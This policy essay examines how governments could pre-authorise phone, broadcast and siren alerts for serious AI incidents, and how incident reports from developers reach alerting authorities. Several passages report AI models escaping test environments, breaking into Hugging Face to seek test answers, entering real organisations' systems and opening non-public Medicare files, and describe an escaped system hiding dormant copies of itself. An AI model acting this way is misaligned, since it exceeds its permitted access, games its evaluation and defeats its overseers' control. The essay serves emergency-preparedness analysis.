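# Pre-authorised public alerts for serious AI incidents: how to set them up and how often to test them

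## How governments send public alerts today

A public alerting channel lets an authority send an urgent message to everyone in an area. The familiar kinds are phone alerts, interruptions to radio and television programmes, and sirens. Governments built them for storms, floods, wildfires and attacks, and most experience of running them comes from those hazards. Whether they could also warn of a serious AI incident is a newer question. Such an incident is one in which an AI system, or somebody's misuse of one, causes or is about to cause death, serious injury or major disruption, though legal definitions differ.

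A warning is useful only if it arrives while people can still act at once to reduce the harm. How fast an authority can send one depends partly on whether it has already decided who may send the alert, what triggers it and how it is worded. Pre-authorisation means settling those points long before an emergency, so that nobody needs new permission during one. The United States and the United Kingdom both have working systems, but they are built rather differently, and the details of each affect what officials could authorise.

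### One alert, from the keyboard to the phone

If a chemical gets into a US county's water supply, the county's emergency managers can warn residents through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs to connect officials to phone networks and broadcasters. To use IPAWS, the county must already be an alerting authority, a body legally and technically entitled to send public alerts. It must also have bought compatible software for writing the messages, because FEMA gives free access to IPAWS but does not supply that software.

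FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) Process Map Playbook* (2023) sets out the steps for sending a public alert. The authority first decides whether the event calls for one. A staff member then opens the software, marks the area, picks an event code from a fixed list, and writes the phone message in 90 characters and again in 360. According to FEMA's checklist, the message should give its source, the threat, the place, what people should do and when, and when to expect the danger to end or more news. The writer checks the text against the county's procedures, gets any approvals they require, and sends it.

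The message uses the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the standard data format that lets one alert feed many delivery systems. CAP divides an alert into labelled fields, such as the event's code, urgency, severity and certainty, the area, and the response the sender wants from the public. Each delivery system takes the fields it can use. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) explains that before IPAWS, officials had to go through a separate process for every pathway.

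FEMA's *Web-Service Interface Design Guidance (IDG)* (2024) describes two kinds of check that the gateway runs on the county's message. The first is that the sender has a valid, unexpired digital certificate, an electronic credential that FEMA issues on registration. The second is that the sender has permission to use this event code in this area, which the gateway checks separately for each channel. If a county has permission for radio but not for phones, the same message would pass for radio and fail for phones. These checks establish that the sender is entitled to send and that the message is in the right form, but not that the water is contaminated. An office that expected to issue warnings about AI incidents would need permission for a suitable event code and area on file beforehand, or the gateway would reject its message.

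Once IPAWS has accepted a message, it passes it on within seconds. Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) carries alerts to phones. The mobile companies work out which masts cover the area, and those masts broadcast the alert. The Emergency Alert System (EAS) carries alerts to radio and television. Stations watch a feed, check the event code against the codes they have agreed to carry, and interrupt their programmes. EAS is designed to let a President address the country within ten minutes, and federal rules require stations to carry a presidential message, but carrying state and local alerts is voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service, most stations do carry them, and no President has yet used IPAWS for a national alert. A third route is the government's weather radio network, where staff at a local forecast office have to put the message into the right format and queue it for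 the transmitter.

The county then checks that the alert went out and decides whether to update or cancel it. Some counties cannot send alerts themselves. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 audit in which local authorities with access to IPAWS covered 70 per cent of the population. Elsewhere, a local official has to ask the state to send the alert, which delays it.

The UK's Emergency Alerts service has a shorter chain. Roger Hargreaves, then head of the Cabinet Office unit that manages national crises, described it to MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Staff on duty around the clock write the message and choose the area from a list that goes down to a single electoral ward. A map shows where the signal may reach beyond that area. A senior official on duty approves the message, and the mobile networks send it from their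 masts. Hargreaves said sending takes moments, but wider approvals may be needed first, including a minister's for any alert to more than a million people. At that time the Cabinet Office sent every alert, though there was a plan to let some local responders send their own later.

### Why phone alerts are not text messages

Both countries rely on cell broadcast, which sends a one-way message from mobile masts to every compatible phone in range, without using phone numbers. FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions About IPAWS* says US networks "primarily" use it. The mast repeats the message for as long as the alert runs, which Hargreaves put at perhaps an hour in a real emergency. Somebody who drives into the area half an hour later therefore still gets the warning. Each alert has its own identifier, so a phone that has already shown it ignores the repeats.

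The practical advantage of cell broadcast is speed. *The End Isn't Nigh* (2023), an opinion post from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), gives the usual delivery time as within ten seconds. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission and had campaigned for a British system, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that cell broadcast delivers perhaps tens of thousands of messages a second, compared with thousands for location-based texts. He added that he was no technical expert. One transmission serves every phone receiving the mast's signal, so the load on the network should not grow with the number of recipients, as it does with individual texts. Alerts that carry more than text may lose some of this advantage. An advisory council to the US communications regulator has proposed showing a map with the alert, but conceded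 that sending both text and map would probably congest networks.

Recipients also do not have to do anything beforehand. The UK government's *About Emergency Alerts* explains that a phone may sound a siren for about ten seconds even on silent, and that the government needs neither the phone's number nor its location. An app works only if people install it and leave it switched on, and Harris doubted that most would. In Britain the alert does not reach phones that are switched off, phones on 2G or 3G networks, or devices with only wifi, according to a government question-and-answer sheet reprinted in Caithness Business' *National Emergency Alert test to be held on 7th September*.

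Cell broadcast does not report which phones received a message. After a national test, British officials had to use network reports, social media and surveys to estimate how many phones it had reached. Location-based texts can provide this information. Harris described an evacuation exercise in a 37-storey building in Melbourne, where such a system found more than 5,100 phones in under ten seconds, reached 97 per cent of them and showed how many people had responded. These texts can also be targeted more precisely than a message sent to every phone in range of a mast. Harris wanted Britain to have both systems. Hargreaves was less enthusiastic about texts. The government had tried them at the start of the covid pandemic, and he called the result "really not very effective". The case for cell broadcast looks strong when a warning must reach a large area quickly, but an authority that uses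 it will need other ways to find out who was missed.

### When the mobile network is down

Phone alerts need working masts, which the emergency may disable. British storm alerts have warned of power cuts and lost mobile coverage. An AI incident might disrupt coverage more than a storm if it were an attack on the phone network or its electricity supply.

Radio is the main fallback in the United States. FEMA equips 77 broadcast stations with backup communications and generators so that they can stay on air during and after a disaster. FEMA's *IPAWS Newsletter* (2023) reports that one opened on Oahu, in Hawaii. It also describes a demonstration of phone alerts sent by satellite to ordinary handsets, which would bypass phone masts. Weather radio adds more than 1,000 transmitters, though people need a special receiver to hear them. Sirens connect to the same gateway through state and local systems.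 A siren can wake people who have no phone or whose phone is dead, but they cannot tell from the sound alone what is wrong or what to do. This would be a serious problem for a danger that nobody has drilled for, though it matters little on a coast where residents have learnt that the siren means a tsunami.

Britain relies on a looser set of alternatives: television and radio bulletins, the Environment Agency's telephone warnings, loudhailers, door-knocking and, in some places, sirens. Hargreaves called the phone alert "one tool in a much broader toolkit". It is less certain how well the other tools would replace it. Descriptions of generators and backup links show that broadcast stations were designed to survive, but a record of one carrying a warning through a blackout would be stronger evidence. Audiences have also moved away from broadcasting. The Congressional Research Service notes that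 51 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 use digital media and streaming as their main technology, and that streaming services have no duty to show EAS alerts.

### What Britain has used its alerts for

The table below covers almost all of the British service's short history. The dates, areas and senders come from the UK government's *Past alerts* and, for the last row, its *Emergency Alert* (2026). The estimates of reach come from Ng's *What to know about the UK's national emergency alert system*.

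| Alert sent | Danger | Sender named in the text | Area and reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2024 | Unexploded wartime bomb | Plymouth City Council | Plymouth; about 50,000 phones |
| 23 May 2024 | Flooding | Environment Agency | Part of Cumbria; about 15,000 phones |
| 6 December 2024 | Storm Darragh | UK government | Wales and south-west England; about 3.5 million people |
| 6 January 2025 | Flooding | Environment Agency | Caravan parks in Leicestershire; about 10,000 phones |
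| 23 January 2025 | Storm Éowyn | UK with Scottish and Northern Ireland governments | Northern Ireland and 22 Scottish council areas |
| 8 January 2026 | Extreme wind | UK government | Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly |
| 14 August 2026 | Wildfires | UK government | England and Wales |

The last of these was by far the largest. In the Cabinet Office press notice *Emergency Alert to be sent to England and Wales* (2026), ministers called it the most extensive use of the system in an active incident. The alert told people not to light disposable barbecues, firepits or fireworks, and to call 999 at any sign of fire. The government sent it on a rolling basis from about 7pm. Davies (2026) reported in *Phones sent emergency alert over wildfires* that phones in Wales received the Welsh text first and the English text six minutes later. That delay hardly mattered for this warning, but it might in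 a faster-moving incident.

The Plymouth alert differs from the other cases and is perhaps the most instructive. The danger was man-made, and the message carried the council's name and gave a route, a time and an instruction to stay outside the cordon. But the authorities were moving the bomb themselves and knew when it would leave. In the other cases they had a forecast, or fires and floods that anyone could see. An AI incident may come with no known timing, forecast or visible danger, so the British record is better evidence that alerts reach people than that officials could decide in time to send one.

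Sky News' *Revealed* (2026) reported that in September 2025 the UK Cabinet Office considered sending a phone alert about possible power shortages in Northern Ireland, where a gas power station was nearing its yearly running limit, but decided against it. A government spokesperson said that the threshold was "strictly reserved for threats to life". Under that rule, an AI incident that caused only disruption, however severe, would not trigger a phone alert.

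### The three parts of pre-authorisation

Pre-authorisation consists of a named sender, an agreed trigger and approved wording. Somebody still has to judge whether the trigger has occurred, but there is no need to argue over whose job that is or what the message should say.

Existing alert systems already include some elements of pre-authorisation. FEMA tells US authorities to prepare message templates, an internal alerting plan and operating procedures in advance, and to state in their applications for access which event codes they intend to use. By 2023, Britain's Cabinet Office had agreed with the Environment Agency that the agency's local operations could request flood alerts without new central approval. The alerts for storms Darragh and Éowyn also seem to follow a template, since they match almost sentence for sentence, including the advice about torches and power packs.

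The trigger is the least settled of the three. Hargreaves told MPs that there was no defined threshold. Officials looked for a risk to life, a bounded area, a specific action that people could take and some urgency, and then used judgment. That may be tolerable for weather, where officials can rely largely on forecasters' red warnings. Harris wanted protocols "worked out well in advance", so that a request would not have to go from a local responder through an organisation and up to the Cabinet Office while the danger grew.

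### Is there an alert for AI incidents?

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the event codes authorised for the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Some cover specific events, such as avalanches, dust storms and child abductions, while two others are general. FEMA's *Event Code Descriptions for Use with IPAWS* (2025) defines a civil danger warning as a warning of an event that endangers a significant civilian population, such as contaminated water or a military or terrorist attack, and the National Weather Service uses the same description. A civil emergency message covers a significant threat to public safety or property that is under way or imminent. Neither definition depends on what caused the danger, so an authority with permission to use these codes could probably use one of them if an AI system had caused the contamination or helped with the attack. Britain's alert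 service is even less restrictive, because it can be used for any type of life-threatening emergency.

We do not know whether any government had gone further by late 2026 and created an alert category, event code or written plan specifically for AI incidents. The American and British documents cited here cannot settle the question, which would require searching each country's code lists and emergency plans, some of them unpublished. A general code would get a message about an AI incident through the gateway, but the sender, trigger and wording would still need to be decided.

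## Deciding which AI incidents call for a public alert

Officials could probably send a warning about an AI incident under a general event code, but the code doesn't specify when to use it. Nobody issues red warnings for AI systems as forecasters do for storms, so an alerting authority might have only minutes to judge an incident it only partly understands. It needs a short set of criteria agreed in advance, and the alert format already includes most of them.

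### Four questions to ask before sending

The sender of a CAP alert must rate the event's severity, urgency and certainty. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, from the standards body OASIS, defines a "severe" event as a significant threat to life or property and an "extreme" one as an extraordinary threat. "Immediate" urgency means that people should act at once, and "expected" means within the next hour. An event is "observed" if it has happened or is under way, and "likely" if its probability is above roughly 50 per cent. Under US regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, an imminent-threat alert can go to phones only if the event is rated severe or extreme, immediate or expected, and observed or likely.

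Advice to the public, by contrast, is optional in CAP. A sender may leave out the instruction, and one of the permitted codes for the recommended response is "None". This rarely matters for a flood, since most people have some idea what to do, but it matters a great deal for AI, because an official could truthfully describe an incident as extreme, immediate and observed and still have nothing useful to tell anyone. The test therefore needs a fourth question, which is whether the people receiving the alert can take protective action now.

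American guidance already tends to base the decision to send an alert on whether the public needs to act. The first question for officials in FEMA's *Best Practices for Alerting Authorities using Wireless Emergency Alerts* is whether the public must act immediately to avoid or limit damage. The checklist in the Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *Statewide Alert, Warning and Notification Best Practices Guide* (2020) includes a similar item. The rule for child abduction alerts is stricter, because police must have enough detail to believe that a broadcast will help.

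"Watch the news" should probably not count as a protective action. CAP has a response code for it, but if it counted, every incident would pass. Most people who get the alert should be able to take the action, and it should still be worth taking if officials are partly wrong about what happened. Boiling tap water meets both conditions. A federal fact sheet, the *At-a-Glance Guide for Creating Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEAs)* (2015), adds the question of whether some other means would deliver the information fast enough. If a company can email the few thousand customers at risk, there is little reason to alert every phone in the county.

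The 50 per cent minimum for certainty suits AI incidents rather badly. An alert is worth sending, roughly, when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm people would avoid by acting, and *C* is the expense and disruption the alert causes, plus any trust lost if it proves false. Suppose that *C* is a hundredth of *H* for a notice to boil water. The notice is then worth sending at any probability above 1 per cent. Evacuating a city might require a probability well above 50 per cent, and a fixed minimum doesn't allow for this difference. Officials can sometimes get round the minimum by describing what they have observed, such as intruders in control of a treatment plant, instead of the contamination they only suspect. That seems fair where the intrusion is itself dangerous, but someone determined to send an alert could use the same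 reasoning to justify one on almost any suspicion.

Britain's threat-to-life rule sets no numerical minimum. In a ministerial answer on the site Parallel Parliament, the government said its criteria would also include whether the alert system suits the event, and that it would not take "a scenario driven approach". This is sensible, because a list of approved scenarios would leave out incidents that nobody foresaw. The kinds of incident below are therefore better used as practice cases than as triggers for an alert.

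### Five kinds of incident

The values in this table are judgments about typical cases, not official classifications. Attacks on essential services have two rows because a payment failure differs so much from a water or power failure.

| Incident | Severity | Urgency | Certainty when officials first hear | Can people act now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run cyberattack stops water or power | Severe or extreme | Immediate | Observed | Yes |
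| AI-run cyberattack stops payments | Moderate at first | Expected | Observed | Hardly |
| Pathogen made with AI help | Extreme | Depends on whether anyone has released it | Often only possible | Once there is a known place or symptom |
| Malicious software spreading on personal devices | Usually moderate | Immediate | Observed | Sometimes |
| Forged official messages at scale | Depends on what they tell people to do | Immediate | Observed | Yes, by ignoring them |
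| AI agent outside its developer's control, no public effect yet | Unknown | Unknown | Escape observed, harm unknown | No |

An attack on the water supply is the easiest case for an alert, because people can boil water, store it or stop drinking it. They can do less about a power cut, beyond saving their phone battery, keeping warm and checking on neighbours who rely on medical equipment. That may justify an alert in a freezing week but not on a mild afternoon. Neither alert would need to mention AI, since the effect on the public is the same whether a person or an AI agent caused the disruption.

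George Franco, a retired US Army officer, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in several regions at once, so that the usual help from unaffected regions would run short. If he is right, households would have to cope alone for longer, which is a reason to warn them early. Franco also wants governments to encourage people to store water, food, medicine and cash at home. This bears on the fourth question, because an alert telling people to use their stored water helps only those who have some.

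The British rule would exclude a payments failure, by contrast, because hardly anyone is in danger in the first hours after cards stop working. The obvious advice, to get cash, would make things worse if everybody followed it. An alert would begin to make sense only if the failure lasted until people could not buy food or medicine, and it would then be about where to get them.

With a pathogen, the severity is clear but almost everything else is uncertain. Officials might learn that someone had used an AI model to design a virus long before they knew whether anyone had made it. At that stage there is nobody to warn, and the police and public health agencies should handle it. An alert is useful if the attacker releases the virus at a known place and time, because people who were there can seek treatment and others can stay away. FEMA's code for hazardous materials already covers the release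 of a biological agent. If the disease is already spreading generally, people need weeks of advice, which press conferences and doctors can give better than an alert. None of these decisions depends on how much AI helped the attacker, though that might greatly affect how often officials face them.

When malicious software infects personal devices, the phone receiving the alert may itself be infected, and an instruction to switch it off would also cut its owner off from the next message. Device makers can often send a repair directly to the affected models without alerting anyone else. A phone alert would be reasonable only if the software spread faster than the repair, threatened life or a great deal of property, and could be stopped by something simple such as turning off wifi. Software that disabled emergency calls might qualify.

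Forged official messages can cause harm when people follow them. If thousands of residents receive a convincing order to evacuate along a road that leads towards a wildfire, a genuine alert telling them to ignore it and stay put could save lives. But recipients would then have two official-looking messages and have to decide which to trust. The UK government lets people check on its website whether an alert is genuine, which helps those who still have a connection and think to look. Forged statements that put nobody in danger, such as fake remarks by a minister, would not meet the test for a public alert, however many there were.

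An AI agent that has escaped its developer's control does not qualify for a public alert as long as it has not affected the public. The incident could become extremely serious, but an alert would give people nothing to do right away, and officials would not know which area to alert.

The government's response could change that judgment, and may be the clearest reason to alert the public about an escaped AI agent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses to an uncontrolled system into three classes. The mildest includes monitoring and isolating particular systems, which ordinary people would not notice. The middle class includes shutting down computer networks. The most severe includes shutting down electricity and other critical infrastructure, which would cause catastrophic damage, and the paper notes that the loss of power could threaten people on life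 support. An alert before a planned shutdown would easily pass all four questions. Officials would know the area and the hour because they had chosen them, much as the authorities in Plymouth knew when their bomb would be moved.

### The breaches of 2026

A real case of an escaped agent occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with some of their normal safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, to look for the answers to the test.

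The damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that its models had also used a small number of accounts on other services, again without evidence of wider harm. SecurityBrief UK reported that Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and review recent account activity.

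Under the four questions, this counted as an observed event, and account holders had good reason to act promptly. But there was no known threat to life, and the protective action helped only account holders, whom Hugging Face could contact directly. A phone alert would have disturbed millions of people who had never heard of the company.

This was harder to judge at the time than it looks now. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the attack, and OpenAI did not publicly connect its models to the attack until 21 July. In those five days, an official could reasonably have wondered whether the same system was also inside a hospital or a power company. That would have been a good reason to call hospitals and power companies, but not to alert the public, who could have done nothing with the information.

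The attack prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to re-examine its own security tests. Franco reports in Small Wars Journal that it found three cases in which models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered the systems of real organisations. Meta, a firm called Frontier Security and the UK's AI Security Institute also reported possible rogue behaviour by AI systems, according to Franco. None of these events comes near the threshold for a phone alert, because only the owners of the affected systems needed a warning and there were few enough of them to telephone individually.

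If the agents had altered software that thousands of companies download, the incident would have been worse, but the urgent advice would still have been for the companies' engineers. Residents would have needed to know only if that software had then interfered with something like water treatment, and officials could have treated that like any other contamination. OpenAI expects incidents like the one in July to become more common as models get better at hacking. The 2026 breaches show that AI agents can get into real organisations without anyone intending it. That is a reason to have a test ready for deciding when to alert the public, even though none of these cases would have met it.

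### Arguments against AI alerts

The main reason to plan AI alerts is to avoid improvising them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, urged the US government to write plans for particular AI emergencies, with triggers that specify when to activate them. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, likewise want emergency powers with conditions that governments have defined in advance. Neither work is about phone alerts, and one can accept the argument for plans but doubt, for several reasons, that they should include a siren on every phone.

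*There would be nothing to advise.* This objection is correct for many AI incidents, including all the breaches of 2026, but not for an attack on a water supply. Governments can also make advice possible where it is now lacking, by persuading people to keep supplies at home or by telling them ahead of time where to go if the phones fail.

*Nobody would know the cause in time.* *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, provides some evidence for this. It describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the President's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. About a week later in the game, they learnt that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or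 a rogue AI.

But those were decisions about how the country should respond to the attacker. A household that has lost its water needs the same advice in each case. Hugging Face's advice to its users was sound several days before anyone publicly identified the models responsible. The cause does matter in one respect, because officials should be slower to announce that the water is safe again if an AI agent may have falsified a treatment plant's readings. They can still send the first warning without knowing the cause, provided it does not name a culprit.

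*The alert would alarm people.* Some alarm is intended. FEMA describes the sound as intentionally disruptive and warns that it may alarm the public. It also says that roughly half of phones cannot yet apply the most precise geographical targeting, so people more than 20 miles outside the danger area may well get the message. An alert that mentioned a rogue AI would probably frighten more of them than a flood alert would.

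Sociologists who study disasters, from Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s onwards, have mostly found that fear rarely turns into mass panic. People who receive a warning tend to look for confirmation, find their families and help those nearby. Officials more often have to worry that people will do too little or start too late. These findings are a good reason not to withhold a warning of real danger merely for fear of panic. But they come from fires, floods, earthquakes and bombings, where people can usually see or at least picture the threat, and they may apply less well to a danger people know only from films.

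The finding that crowds behave well in burning buildings carries over least well to money. A bank run can happen without anyone panicking, because it is sensible to withdraw your savings if enough other customers are withdrawing theirs. An alert about a payments failure could start a run by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard about it. This risk is a further reason not to send phone alerts about a payments failure unless the failure threatens people's access to food or medicine.

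One objection is that a public alert would help the attacker, who may receive it along with everyone else in the area. If officials announce that they have found intruders in the power grid, a human attacker might act sooner and an AI agent might hide. When harm has already reached the public, the alert need not tell the attacker anything new. An attacker who has shut off the water already knows that it is off, and the alert can describe the danger and what people should do without revealing what investigators have found.

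The planned shutdown is a much harder case. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile AI system might respond to containment by leaving dormant copies of itself on other devices. That is a reason to give no warning, but patients on home ventilators need notice. Neither consideration obviously outweighs the other. An hour's warning might give some patients time to reach a hospital, but it might also give the system time to copy itself many times. Any government that includes shutdowns in its plans should decide beforehand how much warning it would give, since it is unlikely to weigh the question well during an incident.

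*Politicians would misuse it.* A government could send an alert about "AI interference" to discredit an unwelcome video before an election, or to damage a company it disliked. Existing safeguards are limited. An American alerting authority sets the values for severity, urgency and certainty itself, and FEMA does not review or approve what it writes. The regulation sets minimum values for imminent-threat alerts but none for a national alert, which the President, a designee or the head of FEMA may issue.

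A published test would not stop a determined official from misusing the system, but it would let everyone else judge the alert against it afterwards. The requirement for a protective action is especially useful because an instruction such as "boil your water" is difficult to turn into propaganda. An alert that tells people only what to believe about an event should arouse suspicion. For the same reason, forged messages ought to qualify for an alert only when they are sending people into physical danger. The Chatham House paper also recommends judicial limits and strict transparency rules for emergency powers.

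### Below the threshold

Most AI incidents will fail the test, but some will still deserve a public statement, often one that is slower, longer and less startling than a phone alert. If the people at risk are few and identifiable, the affected company can contact them directly, as it could in July. If many people are at risk but they have time, a website, press conference or broadcast is enough.

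American officials already have an alert code for part of this middle ground. FEMA's local area emergency code covers an event that is not a significant threat in itself but might escalate or disrupt important services, such as a disruption to electricity or a possible terrorist threat for which officials ask the public to remain alert. The code would suit an AI incident that officials were watching with concern. Phone alerts require a significant threat to life or property, so an alert that uses this code correctly would seem to belong on radio and television, not on phones.

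Terrorism bulletins offer another model. The US Department of Homeland Security issues them to describe a general threat, without claiming to know of a particular attack. An AI bulletin could do the same for a threat such as a wave of attacks by AI agents on small businesses. It could run to two pages, with separate advice for different readers and an account of what investigators did not yet know, which would not fit in a 360-character alert. But few people would read it, so a bulletin is suitable only when the public can safely wait to hear about the threat from journalists or employers.

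Article 23(7) of the NIS2 directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, also allows authorities to inform the public about a significant cyber incident. This fits the lower tier well because it is a power to publish information, not an alert system. It would cover a cyberattack run by AI, but a pathogen or a set of forged videos would need some other legal basis.

Advisories are also the right place to explain what an AI incident means. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that officials and experts prepare to frame an AI crisis so that the public understands it and supports the response, "while avoiding panic, misinformation and misattribution". They offer no evidence of how likely panic would be, but they support their concern about misattribution with the example of the covid pandemic, in which rival accounts of the virus's origin fed political division and conspiracy theories.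 Chatham House's proposals include joint investigations by several countries, exercises in which officials practise framing, and a public role for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes might be more credible than the companies whose systems caused the incident.

Beyond warning people, these proposals would have governments present an AI crisis as a shared international threat, because that could make agreement on AI rules possible afterwards. That aim may be worthy, but it is political and should stay out of phone alerts. A resident who suspects that the government is using a warning to build support for a treaty has a reason to ignore the next one. The same framing does much less harm in a bulletin or a speech, where people can argue with it.

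A bulletin can also prepare people for an alert that may follow. If officials were tracking an escaped agent, they could announce that they would send a phone alert if it interfered with water, power or emergency calls, and explain what people should do in each case. Until then, people could take the absence of an alert to mean they had nothing to do, but they would be right only if officials knew what the agent was doing. In July even the developer was slow to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

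## Getting reports from AI developers to the alerting authority

Before officials can decide whether to issue an alert, somebody has to notice the danger, which takes a time *D*, and report it to the authority, which takes a further time *N*. The alert can therefore go out no sooner than *D* + *N* after the danger begins. Cell broadcast has cut the sending time to seconds, but *D* + *N* can still be weeks.

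The developer of an AI system will often be the first to know about an incident, because it holds the records of what its models did. But Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July attack, and a water company would probably notice contaminated water before any developer did. If an agent is unnoticed inside somebody else's network, however, or a model has helped a customer plan an attack, officials may hear nothing unless the developer tells them.

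### What the laws require

Several governments now require or ask developers to report serious incidents. The American entries in the table below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the state's RAISE Act. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in biometrics, employment or access to essential services. For the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models and for China, the table relies on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a judgment based on the kind of body that receives the report.

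| Rule and start date | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Can the recipient alert the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models, to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours to an "appropriate" authority if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES probably can; other authorities vary |
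| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same developers, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | As in California, but reasonable belief is enough | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market regulators or the EU's AI Office | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably not |
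| EU code of practice, July 2025, voluntary | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; other limits for other harms | Probably not |
| China's AI rules and guidelines, updated September 2025 | Providers of generative AI services, to regulators | Ten categories of security incident, at four levels of severity | Zhang and colleagues' survey gives none | Unclear |

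The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little to apply to before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national governance arrangements.

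The two-day limit for infrastructure looks like the most useful European deadline for public warning, but it may rarely apply. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance would have companies in sectors with equivalent duties, such as those under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under their own sector's rules. The limit also covers only a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to the draft text in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). Read literally, that might exclude the loss of a water supply that engineers can restore the following week.

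When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, while New York's 72 hours can also run from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed California's version and that legislators secured the stricter one in negotiation. Suppose a company has good grounds on a Monday to believe an incident has occurred but takes ten days to confirm it. Its report would be due by Thursday in New York, but might not be due in California until 25 days after that Monday.

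Both states define a reportable incident in much the same words (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and this definition is the weakest part of both laws for public alerting. Three of its four branches require that harm has already happened: a stolen or tampered model has led to death or injury, a model out of control has done so, or a "catastrophic risk" has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth branch, which can apply before anyone is hurt, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law would clearly require a report if thieves had stolen a dangerous model but not yet used it, which is when officials could do most with the news.

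An earlier text of New York's bill, on the State Senate site, covered a broader set of reportable incidents. It included a model acting without a user's request, and the theft or escape of a model, provided that the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would have produced more reports of events that led to no emergency, but some reports would have arrived in time for a public alert.

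### Reports that reach the wrong office

Cal OES coordinates emergencies and can probably send a public alert, so it is a sensible recipient for California's ordinary reports, which are due within 15 days. But the 24-hour notice, which covers imminent risk of death, might go to a police force that cannot send an alert. The enacted text lets the developer choose any authority appropriate to the incident, including a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Published accounts differ over who receives this notice. CalMatters (2025) describes it as a report to the state, while an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a report to law enforcement.

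Neither state requires the first recipient of a report to pass it on. Cal OES "may" send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and must strongly consider trade secrets and security when it does. New York's office has similar discretion. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests, which probably makes companies more willing to be frank. The exemption shouldn't hinder an alert, because the alert doesn't have to mention the model.

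The Californian link could weaken further because Cal OES can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to report to California. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send their federal reports to the state office at the same time. California would do well to adopt that requirement before it recognises any federal rule.

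Even the shortest legal deadline is slow for public alerting. American phone alerts are for dangers that call for action immediately or within the hour, so a company that reported within 24 hours could comply fully with the law and still be most of a day late. An alert would depend on companies reporting much sooner than the law requires.

### Counting the days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

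The split of the 84 days between detection and notification depends on when in August OpenAI found out. Detection took 44 days and notification 40 if it found out on the 1st, or 74 and 10 days if it found out on the 31st. The table shows how much time each deadline would have saved if it had applied and the report had gone to Australia.

| Deadline after discovery | Days saved if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Days saved if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
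|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 39 | 9 |
| 72 hours | 37 | 7 |
| 5 days | 35 | 5 |
| 15 days | 25 | 0 |

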